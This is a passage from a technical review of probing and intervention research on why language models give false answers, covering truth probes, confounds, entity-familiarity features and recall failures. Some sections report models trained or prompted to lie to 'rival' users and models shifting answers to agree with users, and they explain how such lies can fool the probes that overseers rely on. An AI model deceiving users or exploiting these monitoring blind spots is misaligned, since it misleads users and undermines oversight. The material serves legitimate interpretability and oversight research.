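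The choice of method also matters in real models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested the difference of means and a regularised logistic probe on prepared right and wrong answers, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.834, and the probe had 0.952. When they removed the difference of means from the hidden states, detection fell to chance. The algebra nearly guarantees this result, because a linear probe relies on a difference between the two groups' averages.

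This line of research developed between 2022 and 2024. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify hidden states as belonging to true or false statements. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) recounts how Collin Burns and colleagues worked without labels, searching for a direction consistent with the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a linear direction separated true from false statements and still did so on new topics and sentence structures. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised the first serious objection when they found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

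### General and specific directions

Later studies disagreed about whether models have one truth direction or many. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset generalised poorly to others. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports that these probes carried over between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks that need different skills. Lee and colleagues found that the average differences from separate datasets were orthogonal, so a score along one direction does not indicate position along another.

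In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both camps are partly right, because general and specific directions coexist. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The same probes were close to chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all the data did well in every case. Poor transfer between datasets therefore doesn't prove that no shared direction exists, because the training data may not have been varied enough to find it.

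To show that specific directions exist as well, the researchers removed the general ones. If *v* is a truth direction of length 1, one can erase it from every hidden state with

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

and train a new probe on what is left. They repeated this step until they had removed several directions shared by all or some of the types. Probes trained on a single type were still accurate on that type, but fell to near chance on the others.

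Ying and colleagues also looked for a way to predict transfer from the directions themselves. For two probe directions *a* and *b*, they calculated

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This predicted almost all the variation in transfer between datasets (*R*² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine between the directions predicted much less (*R*² = 0.56). The result is less surprising than it looks. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a high value means that the new probe ranks statements much as a probe trained on that data would. It also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so an overseer couldn't use it to find out in advance whether a probe would work on an unfamiliar kind of question.

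Finally, they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the directions while it processed 1,024 short factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to that of a wrong one. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Neither had much effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. A direction can therefore be good for monitoring but of little use for correcting errors.

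### Negation, layers and prompts

The failure on negated statements depends on the layer being probed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities and countries, then tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

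A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this inversion. It would score "Paris is in France" high, but it would also score "Paris is not in France" high and "Paris is not in Australia" low. The measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses its meaning under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and a direction that keeps its meaning explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the stable direction dominated. An overseer who used an early layer would mistake a strong association for truth, as some of the models in the previous section did in their answers.

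Even at layer 25, a good layer for probing, a probe trained on single facts worked on negations and pairs of facts but not on statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore did contain a truth signal for the longer lists, but along a different direction from the one learned on two cities.

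The directions also changed with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became nearly orthogonal to those for bare statements. The four models they tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found better transfer in a related test. Probes trained on plain text scored 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B when the same kind of statement appeared in a chat format.

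### Other properties that look like truth

Even a probe that transfers well may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether two Qwen3 models had solved hard mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.81, but a classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77–0.78.

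A probe might also be tracking likelihood rather than truth, because true statements tend to be more probable continuations than false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing prompts that made false answers more likely than true ones. A probe in the style of Marks and Tegmark still scored 0.98 in Llama 3.3 70B, so it was not just tracking likelihood.

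The same probe failed a test that set correctness against compliance with instructions. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared the hidden states for "(13)", which is right but badly formatted, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The probe scored 0.07, meaning it nearly always ranked the compliant wrong answer higher. All but one of the other published probes tested also scored below chance, and the exception had given reversed readings elsewhere.

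Von Klinski and colleagues then added training questions with an instruction to answer falsely. The resulting probe scored 1.00 on both tests. Since they had designed the training data to remove these two confounds, the result shows that the remedy works for known confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, another probe scored almost perfectly on all their confound tests but scored 0.17 on true and false answers that followed a prompt to play a character who denies basic facts.

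### The model's own verdict

The most troublesome confound in diagnosing false answers is the model's own judgement of whether its answer is right. This judgement usually matches the truth, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could be detecting either one. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by finding answers on which they conflict.

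For each question, Lu sampled eight answers from the model and picked one right answer and one wrong one. The model then had to say whether each was correct, and Lu kept the pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. This gives four groups:

| | Model judges its answer correct | Model judges its answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
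| Wrong answer | C | D |

For example, a model that answers 197 for 14 × 14 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 puts that answer in group C. Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the request for a verdict. If *μ* is the average state of a group, the obvious way to build a truth direction is to compare the groups where everything agrees, *μ*(A) − *μ*(D). This difference is the sum of two parts:

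verdict direction = [(*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) + (*μ*(C) − *μ*(D))] / 2

correctness direction = [(*μ*(A) − *μ*(C)) + (*μ*(B) − *μ*(D))] / 2

The verdict direction is found by comparing accepted answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness direction by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones while holding the verdict fixed. A probe that mainly tracks correctness should rank group B (correct but rejected) above group C (incorrect but accepted). The opposite ranking would suggest that the probe mainly tracks the verdict.

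Lu fitted directions on mathematics questions and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa, in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The direction computed as the difference in means between right and wrong answers ranked C above B in all eight tests (AUROC 0.57–0.87), so it tracked the verdict even though its training labels recorded only correctness. The verdict direction also predicted the verdict in all eight tests (AUROC 0.57–0.93).

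The correctness direction scored below chance every time (0.17–0.44). In groups B and C the verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so a direction that still overlaps with the verdict will rank the answers backwards. This probably explains the low scores, in which case averaging over the four groups did not fully separate correctness from the verdict.

The study selected questions that a model answers both rightly and wrongly and judges with confidence, so it doesn't show how common the conflicts are in ordinary use. But group C contains the errors that an overseer most needs to catch, and an ordinary correctness probe tends to give them high scores. Similarly, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's reading changed with whichever answer the model kept. Some studies also suggest that hidden states mainly track whether recall has taken place,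 regardless of what it produces.

### When two labels agree on every training example

The self-judgement problem is an example of a more general problem. If two properties have the same value on every training example, the training data can't show which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game built to study deliberate deception. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

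Consider a probe trained only on conversations with allies. The scores in this table are invented, and show a probe that happens to follow the prescribed answer:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the ally rows, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe on either label produces the same probe. In the rival rows, this probe scores 0.2 when the true bit is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0. It therefore ranks the pair incorrectly for the truth, with an AUROC of 0, and correctly for the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 1.

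The two values always add up to 1, because swapping the labels turns every positive case into a negative one. Each pair that the probe ranked correctly becomes an error, each error becomes correct, and a tie counts as half either way:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

If the probe had scored the rival rows 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the values would have been reversed, and the ally rows would not have changed.

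Jayabahu observed the effect in Gemma-2-9B after training it with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the bit could still be decoded from them. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance until layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so a copied token probably does not explain that result.

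A related experiment shows that a probe can score well in validation and still fail on other conversations. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. On one variant, a newly trained probe and one carried over from a reference prompt were both 100% accurate on conversations with allies. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, the new probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.080, while the carried-over probe's was 0.986.

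Aliasing can arise without any deception. If a probe is trained on statements about capital cities that the model has learned correctly and that haven't changed, "true today" and "true according to the training text" give the same labels. The labels differ only when a fact has changed since the training text was written, as with PSG's coach, and the probe's accuracy on capitals doesn't show which one it will track. Detecting outdated knowledge therefore requires a probe trained on facts that have changed.

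### Predicting the type of error

Most truth probes output one number, but hidden states may contain more detailed information about an error. To test this, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five types: the model mostly declined to answer, mostly answered correctly, kept giving the same wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave many different answers. They found that probes could predict which type a question belonged to from the hidden states.

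This is the closest that truth probing has come to diagnosing the cause of a false answer. Once trained, such a probe could replace 30 samples with a single reading. However, the types describe behaviour, so an overseer would learn from a perfect prediction only what the 30 samples would have shown. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, there could still be any of several causes.

Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe on a model's hidden states sometimes ranked the right answer above the wrong one the model consistently gave. This finding bears more directly on the cause of the error, because such a ranking means that something in the hidden states distinguishes the two answers, which makes plain ignorance a less likely explanation.

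Subhnil and colleagues tried to go beyond behaviour with failed attempts at mathematics problems. They restarted Qwen3 models from several points in each failed attempt and counted how often the new continuations reached the right answer. If *V*(*t*) is the success rate when restarting after step *t*, the best chance still available at that step is

*V**(*t*) = max *V*(*t*′) over all *t*′ ≥ *t*

When this was 0.1 or less from the start, they called the failure a capability gap, the nearest equivalent of ignorance. When it stayed above 0.1 throughout, they called the failure a near miss. In the remaining cases, it fell to 0.1 or below partway through, so one step had ruined an attempt that could have succeeded.

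In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right failed to flag 81% of the attempts ruined by one step and 47% of the near misses. It missed capability gaps at a rate within 2 percentage points of that for ruined attempts, so its threshold barely distinguished a missing ability from a single bad step.

A second probe, trained mainly on the success rates, reversed the order of the other two types. The first probe scored a ruined attempt above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second only 40%. Both probes read the same layers, so the order depended on the probe's design. A classifier trained specifically to separate capability gaps from ruined attempts beat the best method without hidden states by only about 0.05 in AUROC. These are reasoning errors, and factual errors may be easier or harder to sort. Still, a probe trained to score correctness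 is a poor substitute for one trained to distinguish the types of error.

### Reading a false answer as "true" or "false"

Suppose an overseer applies a reasonably good truth probe to an answer that turns out to be wrong. A reading of "true" rules out very few explanations for the error. If the model retrieved an outdated fact, its training text supported the answer, so the probe has no basis for reading "false". If the model misread the question, the answer may be correct for the question it did answer, as "Borden" is for Canada's prime minister in early 1920. If the model was ignorant, its weights hold nothing that contradicts the answer, and a plausible name may score high because the model would also judge it correct. Even a recall failure can produce a "true" reading if the probe follows the model's verdict and the model judges its wrong answer to be correct.

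A "false" reading is more informative, since it may mean that the model contains information that contradicts its answer. That would suggest a recall failure, an association that overrode a stored fact, or a deliberate falsehood. But if the probe partly tracks the model's verdict, it may also give low scores to guesses that the model would reject for lack of support. In those cases, the reading reflects missing knowledge instead.

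A "false" reading is also stronger evidence of a recall failure when recall failures are common. Suppose a probe reads "false" for 60% of errors where the weights hold the right fact and for 30% of errors where they don't. By Kim and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B could produce the right answer under some wording for 62% of its errors. At that rate, about 77% of the "false" readings would come from errors where the fact was stored. By the six-attempt test, ignorance accounted for 81–91% of errors on trivia questions. If the share is 85%, only about 26% of the "false" readings would come from errors where the fact was stored, so the same reading would more likely indicate ignorance.

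Scoring other possible answers could reduce the ambiguity. If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, one can replace Chicago with Honolulu and several other large cities in turn and compare the probe's scores. A much higher score for Honolulu than for any other city would be decent evidence that the model had stored the birthplace, while low scores for all of them would fit ignorance better. The comparison cities should be about as closely linked to Obama as Honolulu is, or the probe may just pick out the strongest association.

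This works only if the right answer could be in the weights. Llama-2's training data ended before Luis Enrique was appointed, so when it answered "Tuchel", no candidate's score could show that it knew of the appointment. A high score for Galtier would show at most that the model had stored a more recent coach than the one it named.

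## Interventions on the recall of facts

Even if a probe scores Honolulu well above Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the model's answer may not depend on the information the probe reads. Steering and patching can test whether it does. Researchers have used these interventions to study whether a model recognised the subject of a question, whether a false answer came from a learned link to that subject, and whether the right answer was available inside the model when it gave a wrong one.

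### Features for known and unknown entities

Several of these studies use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state *h* into a small number of parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, called features, and approximates each state as a weighted sum of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant and each *a* is the activation of one feature. Writing *ĥ* for the approximation, training minimises

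‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · (number of features with *a* above zero)

The second term penalises every extra feature, so nearly all the activations are zero for any one state. The few active features often correspond to something recognisable, which researchers identify from the text that activates them. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *d* to its hidden states.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had each model complete facts about them, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest.

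For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones, separately for each of the four types of entity. They chose the feature whose smallest difference across the types was largest, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Unknown-entity features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

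Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined some of the questions without steering and almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-entity feature. Refusals became much rarer when they edited the weights so that no layer could write along that feature's direction. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

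The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers added the known-entity feature. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it decline to answer a question about a famous player.

The features also affected recall. Some attention heads in the upper layers extract facts from the subject, and in Gemma 2 2B these heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known entity. A model that failed to recognise a familiar subject might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it had stored, although the experiment did not test whether this happens without intervention.

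### Control and natural use

Ferrando and colleagues used strong steering in these experiments, adding vectors about twice as long as the hidden states. In their tests at different strengths, Gemma 2 2B at first gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unfamiliar to the model. With moderate steering, it declined to answer. At a strength of 500, within the range used in the main experiments, it described him as a professional soccer player.

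A feature can therefore change a model's behaviour when pushed hard without having much influence at its usual values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim about a feature | Test |
|---|---|
| It tracks a concept | It separates known from unknown entities in new examples |
| It can control a behaviour | Steering changes how often the model abstains |
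| Its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour | Copying its value from an unknown entity makes the model abstain on a known one |
| The model uses it | Copying its value from a known entity stops the model from abstaining on an unknown one, or restoring the feature after an earlier disruption brings the behaviour back |

A probe can support only the first claim. To test whether natural values are enough, Che and Li matched questions about known and unknown entities and calculated

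installation strength = (*A*(known, copied value) − *A*(known)) / (*A*(unknown) − *A*(known))

where *A* is the rate of abstention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value raises the first figure to 15%, the strength is 5/50, or 0.1. The feature would account for a tenth of the difference.

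Che and Li confirmed that the published unknown-entity feature separates the two groups and that strong steering makes Gemma 2 2B abstain. But setting the feature to values within its natural range barely changed the model's behaviour, and copying those values transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. A separately fitted refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so the test was sensitive enough to detect one.

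They also tried a simpler direction, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from unknown entities into known ones had a strong effect, but the reverse had a weak one. This would be expected if other parts of the network carry the same information, so that changing one part is not enough to stop the model from abstaining. Gemma showed the opposite asymmetry, as if the direction were needed for abstention but could not produce it alone. An active unknown-entity feature is therefore good evidence that a name is unfamiliar to the model, but much weaker evidence about why the model answered or declined.

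*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, which raised refusals to 100% for well-known entities and lowered them to 0% for unknown or invented ones. Steering along a second direction, in later layers, reduced refusals without affecting familiarity. Two models could therefore be equally good at recognising unfamiliar names but differ in how often they decline to answer.

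Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a Llama model declined 62.9% of questions and a Qwen model 1.7%. If refusals count as wrong answers in the training data, a probe for self-knowledge may learn to predict refusals instead. Excluding refusals removed about 17% of the Llama probe's advantage over a baseline that used only the prompt, so most of the signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

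### Familiar names and missing facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognition can lead to a false answer in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed. It replaces the model's MLPs with more interpretable components trained to approximate them, then maps how features influence one another and the output. In this account, the decision to answer has three steps.

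1. By default, a question activates "can't answer" features, which promote a refusal.
2. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.
3. With the refusal suppressed, the model produces an answer.

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it gives its default refusal. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or inhibited the "can't answer" ones, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

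The same thing can happen without an intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

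This is a plausible mechanism for confabulation. The name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model gives an answer that fits what it has learned about the person. However, the experiment does not show that the weights held no knowledge of a paper Karpathy did write. A differently worded question might have produced a real paper, in which case the error would be a recall failure. The error also looks partly driven by association, because Karpathy is linked to deep learning.

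Some interventions gave unexpected results. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many effects required activations much higher than those in the original prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding the circuits for a short prompt takes a few hours of human work. A few traced examples can show that this kind of error occurs, but not how common it is.

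Recognising an entity differs from knowing a particular fact about it, partly because of how researchers define "known". Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, a film is known if the model can name its director and release year, even if the model has learned nothing about the cast. A feature read at the end of the film's name also can't indicate whether the model knows the fact needed to complete the prompt, because the hidden state there depends only on the words up to that point. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the hidden state at "Men" would be identical if the prompt continued with "was released in".

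PSG is an example of a familiar name with a missing fact, since Llama-2 could name a former coach but could not have learned who held the job in 2026. If Llama-2 has a known-entity feature like Gemma's, the feature should be active for the club whether the user asks about 2019 or 2026, making an answer more likely in both cases.

A broader study looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model produced its first token, they measured

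Δ = score of the best token that begins an answer − score of the best token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ favours answering, and its sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Because layers update hidden states by addition, one can split Δ into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. The researchers trained adjustable gates on these components to find the ones that affected the decision, about 5% of them in a typical model.

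The components that favoured answering tended to act early, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that these questions were unanswerable, but Δ was still positive for 27% of them on average. Strengthening the abstention components a thousandfold barely reduced this error.

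Nguyen and colleagues describe early pressure to answer, whereas Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. These findings may apply to different models or different questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and documents with information missing. In Şenol and colleagues' tests, how well a model handled incomplete documents poorly predicted how well it handled gaps in its own knowledge. The circuit that Nguyen and colleagues found may therefore play a smaller role when a model lacks an ordinary fact.

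### Errors that depend on the subject

Familiarity helps explain why a model answers at all, but not why it gives one wrong answer instead of another. Cheang and colleagues tested whether false answers depended on the subject of the prompt. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, blocked attention from the subject's tokens, and recorded the probabilities again. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions *P* and *Q*:

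JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

The sums run over all possible tokens. The result is zero if blocking attention doesn't change the distribution, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. Cheang and colleagues called an error association-driven if this value for it was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

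The study used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B, with Wikipedia page views as the measure of popularity. The last row gives association-driven errors as a share of all errors.

| | All subjects | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 29% | 5% | 52% |
| Association-driven errors | 11% | 1% | 14% |
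| Unassociated errors | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| Association-driven share of errors | 16% | 1% | 29% |

Mistral-7B had a similar overall share, 14%. Association-driven errors are a minority even for popular subjects, but their share is larger there than overall. A model can form a strong link to the wrong answer only if its training data contains enough about the subject, which may be why these errors are rare for obscure people.

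These shares depend heavily on the threshold. The method uses the average dependence on the subject among right answers, so it excludes errors that fall even slightly below that average. If the values for right answers are spread evenly around it, about half of the right answers would also fall below it. If association-driven errors have the same spread, the method would miss about half of them, and their true share would be about 32% instead of 16%. A lower threshold would count more of these errors but might also include ordinary guesses.

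Even a large change in the output does not show that the training text linked the subject with the wrong answer. For instance, a model might guess a father's first name from the nationality that a surname suggests. Blocking attention to the surname would then change the output a lot, even though the model had learned nothing about that person. The method also doesn't test whether the weights store the right answer. Asking the same questions in several ways would help distinguish associations that override a stored fact from those that substitute for a missing one.

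Cheang and colleagues next tested how well detectors could distinguish each type of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Basis of the detector | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
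| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The hidden states suggest a reason for the difference. For right answers and association-driven errors, information about the subject reached the last token and made its hidden state specific to that subject. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these states was about 0.2 within each group. For unassociated errors, less of this information reached the last token, and the states were more alike, with an average similarity of about 0.5. The model also spread its probability over more possible answers in these cases. A detector can learn to recognise these signs of a guess, but they are absent when a strong association produces the error.

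Right answers and association-driven errors look similar partly because the researchers labelled errors as association-driven when they depended strongly on the subject. Cheang and colleagues also disrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and found similar effects in both groups. They present this as independent support, but it is only partly independent, because information about the subject reaches the last token through the same attention that they blocked to assign the labels. The poor results for token probability add further evidence, because the labelling did not use the answer's probability.

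Given these results, many truth probes may be detecting whether the model recalled something about the subject. A typical mixture of training errors is mostly unassociated ones, so a probe can score well this way. When a test mixed both types of error, performance fell to about 0.8. An overseer who relied on such a probe would catch many guesses about obscure people but miss many false statements about famous ones.

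Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, with each false answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced association-driven errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to distinguish association-driven errors from correct answers.

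Training on association-driven errors instead worked poorly even for errors of that type, with a refusal rate of 33%. The hidden states for these errors vary from subject to subject, so the model has little shared pattern to learn from.

The first kind of training would also change which errors remain. Out of 100 questions about popular subjects, the model answers 52 correctly, makes association-driven errors on 14 and makes unassociated errors on 34. If the refusal rates above applied equally to popular subjects, it would still give about 37 right answers, 10 association-driven errors and 6 unassociated ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 52% to 69%, but it would give 15 fewer right answers. Association-driven errors, which existing detectors are worst at finding, would rise from 29% to about 62% of the remaining errors.

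### Right answers that the model does not give

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for signs of recall failure inside eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions from PopQA and examined the questions where the first token of the right answer did not rank first, counting only tokens that contain letters or digits.

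One of their methods, the logit lens, converts a hidden state from an earlier layer into token scores as if it came from the final layer. The right answer counted as decodable if it scored higher than every decoy in the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, so a model could not pass by representing only "some city" when the question asked for a birthplace.

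The logit lens found the right answer in 23–42% of failures, depending on the model. A version that corrects for differences between layers found it in 33–43%, and a trained probe in 27–31%. Random ranking against eight decoys would succeed 11% of the time, and a control probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15% of failures. The higher rates for the three methods are good evidence that some hidden states favoured an answer the model did not give. But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures, so they can't reliably show whether a particular answer was present.

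*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) shows the same gap between what researchers can decode from a model and what the model produces. In a controlled setting, a model explicitly refused to answer, but a linear readout could still recover the right answer from its hidden states. Patching the hidden state at one position was enough to make the model give the answer, while restoring the refusal required changes at several positions.

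Ruscio and Thompson explain the wrong choice by the scores at the final layer. A token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state *h* with a vector for that token, and the model selects the right answer only if

margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

is positive. They therefore increased the support for the right token to the median level in the model's successful answers. If *u* is the right token's direction, scaled to length 1, and *T* is that median level, the edit is

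*h*′ = *h* + (*T* − *h*·*u*)*u*

For example, suppose the two tokens' vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. If the right token scores 14, its rival scores 17, and *T* is 20, the edit adds 6 to the right token's score and 0.6 to the rival's. The right token then scores higher, at 20 to 17.6. If the rival had started at 21, it would have risen to 21.6 and remained ahead.

The edit brought the right first token to the top in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. This doesn't show that the models had stored most of the missing facts, because the edit supplies the identity of the right answer and could promote a name that the model had never linked with the subject. It worked in far more cases than those where any method could decode the answer. Ruscio and Thompson found that, in all eight models, failures where the logit lens could decode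 the answer were less likely to be corrected than other failures with similar initial margins.

Correcting the first token also left most answers wrong. When the models continued writing after the edit, 30.5–38% of the failures became fully correct answers. For example, the edit may produce a person's correct first name, and the model may then add the wrong surname. Some of the successes are weak evidence of stored knowledge, because a one-token answer is complete as soon as the edit supplies that token.

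A different experiment gives better evidence of recall failure because it starts from facts the models could produce. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model in which the model answered the same question correctly in one format and wrongly in the other. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run normally. This recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a state from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%.

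The difference between the two prompts was therefore present in the hidden state before the last quarter of the network, and it was specific to the fact. Copying only the outputs of the late MLPs also worked in 50–90% of cases, so these layers can contribute to the right answer. Neither result shows where the failed run first went wrong, because the copied states already contained the effects of successful recall.

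These measurements are sensitive to technical details. An earlier version of the study normalised the final hidden state twice by mistake. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores computed from that state matched the model's first choice only 16% of the time. Increasing support for the right answer therefore appeared almost never to help this model, but in the corrected study it fixed 91% of failures. The corrected study also withdrew a proposed division of models into two groups that was based on such results. Checking that the extracted state reproduces the model's actual output is a simple way to catch such errors.

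Interventions that do not use the right answer are more informative about what the weights hold. *MoRFI* (2026) examined models fine-tuned (trained further) on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. Training on unknown facts made the models worse at answering other questions. Steering with a single sparse-autoencoder feature recovered some of the lost answers, and a version trained only on known facts could also give 72–87% of the recovered answers. Since adding the same feature for every question can't supply a different right answer each time, most of these facts were probably still in the weights when the model failed to produce them.

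## Detecting outdated knowledge

A model can also retrieve a stored fact and still be wrong because the fact has changed since training. Elbadry and colleagues, whose questions included the one about PSG's coach, report that a probe can detect this from a model's hidden states.

### Sorting answers with a dated record

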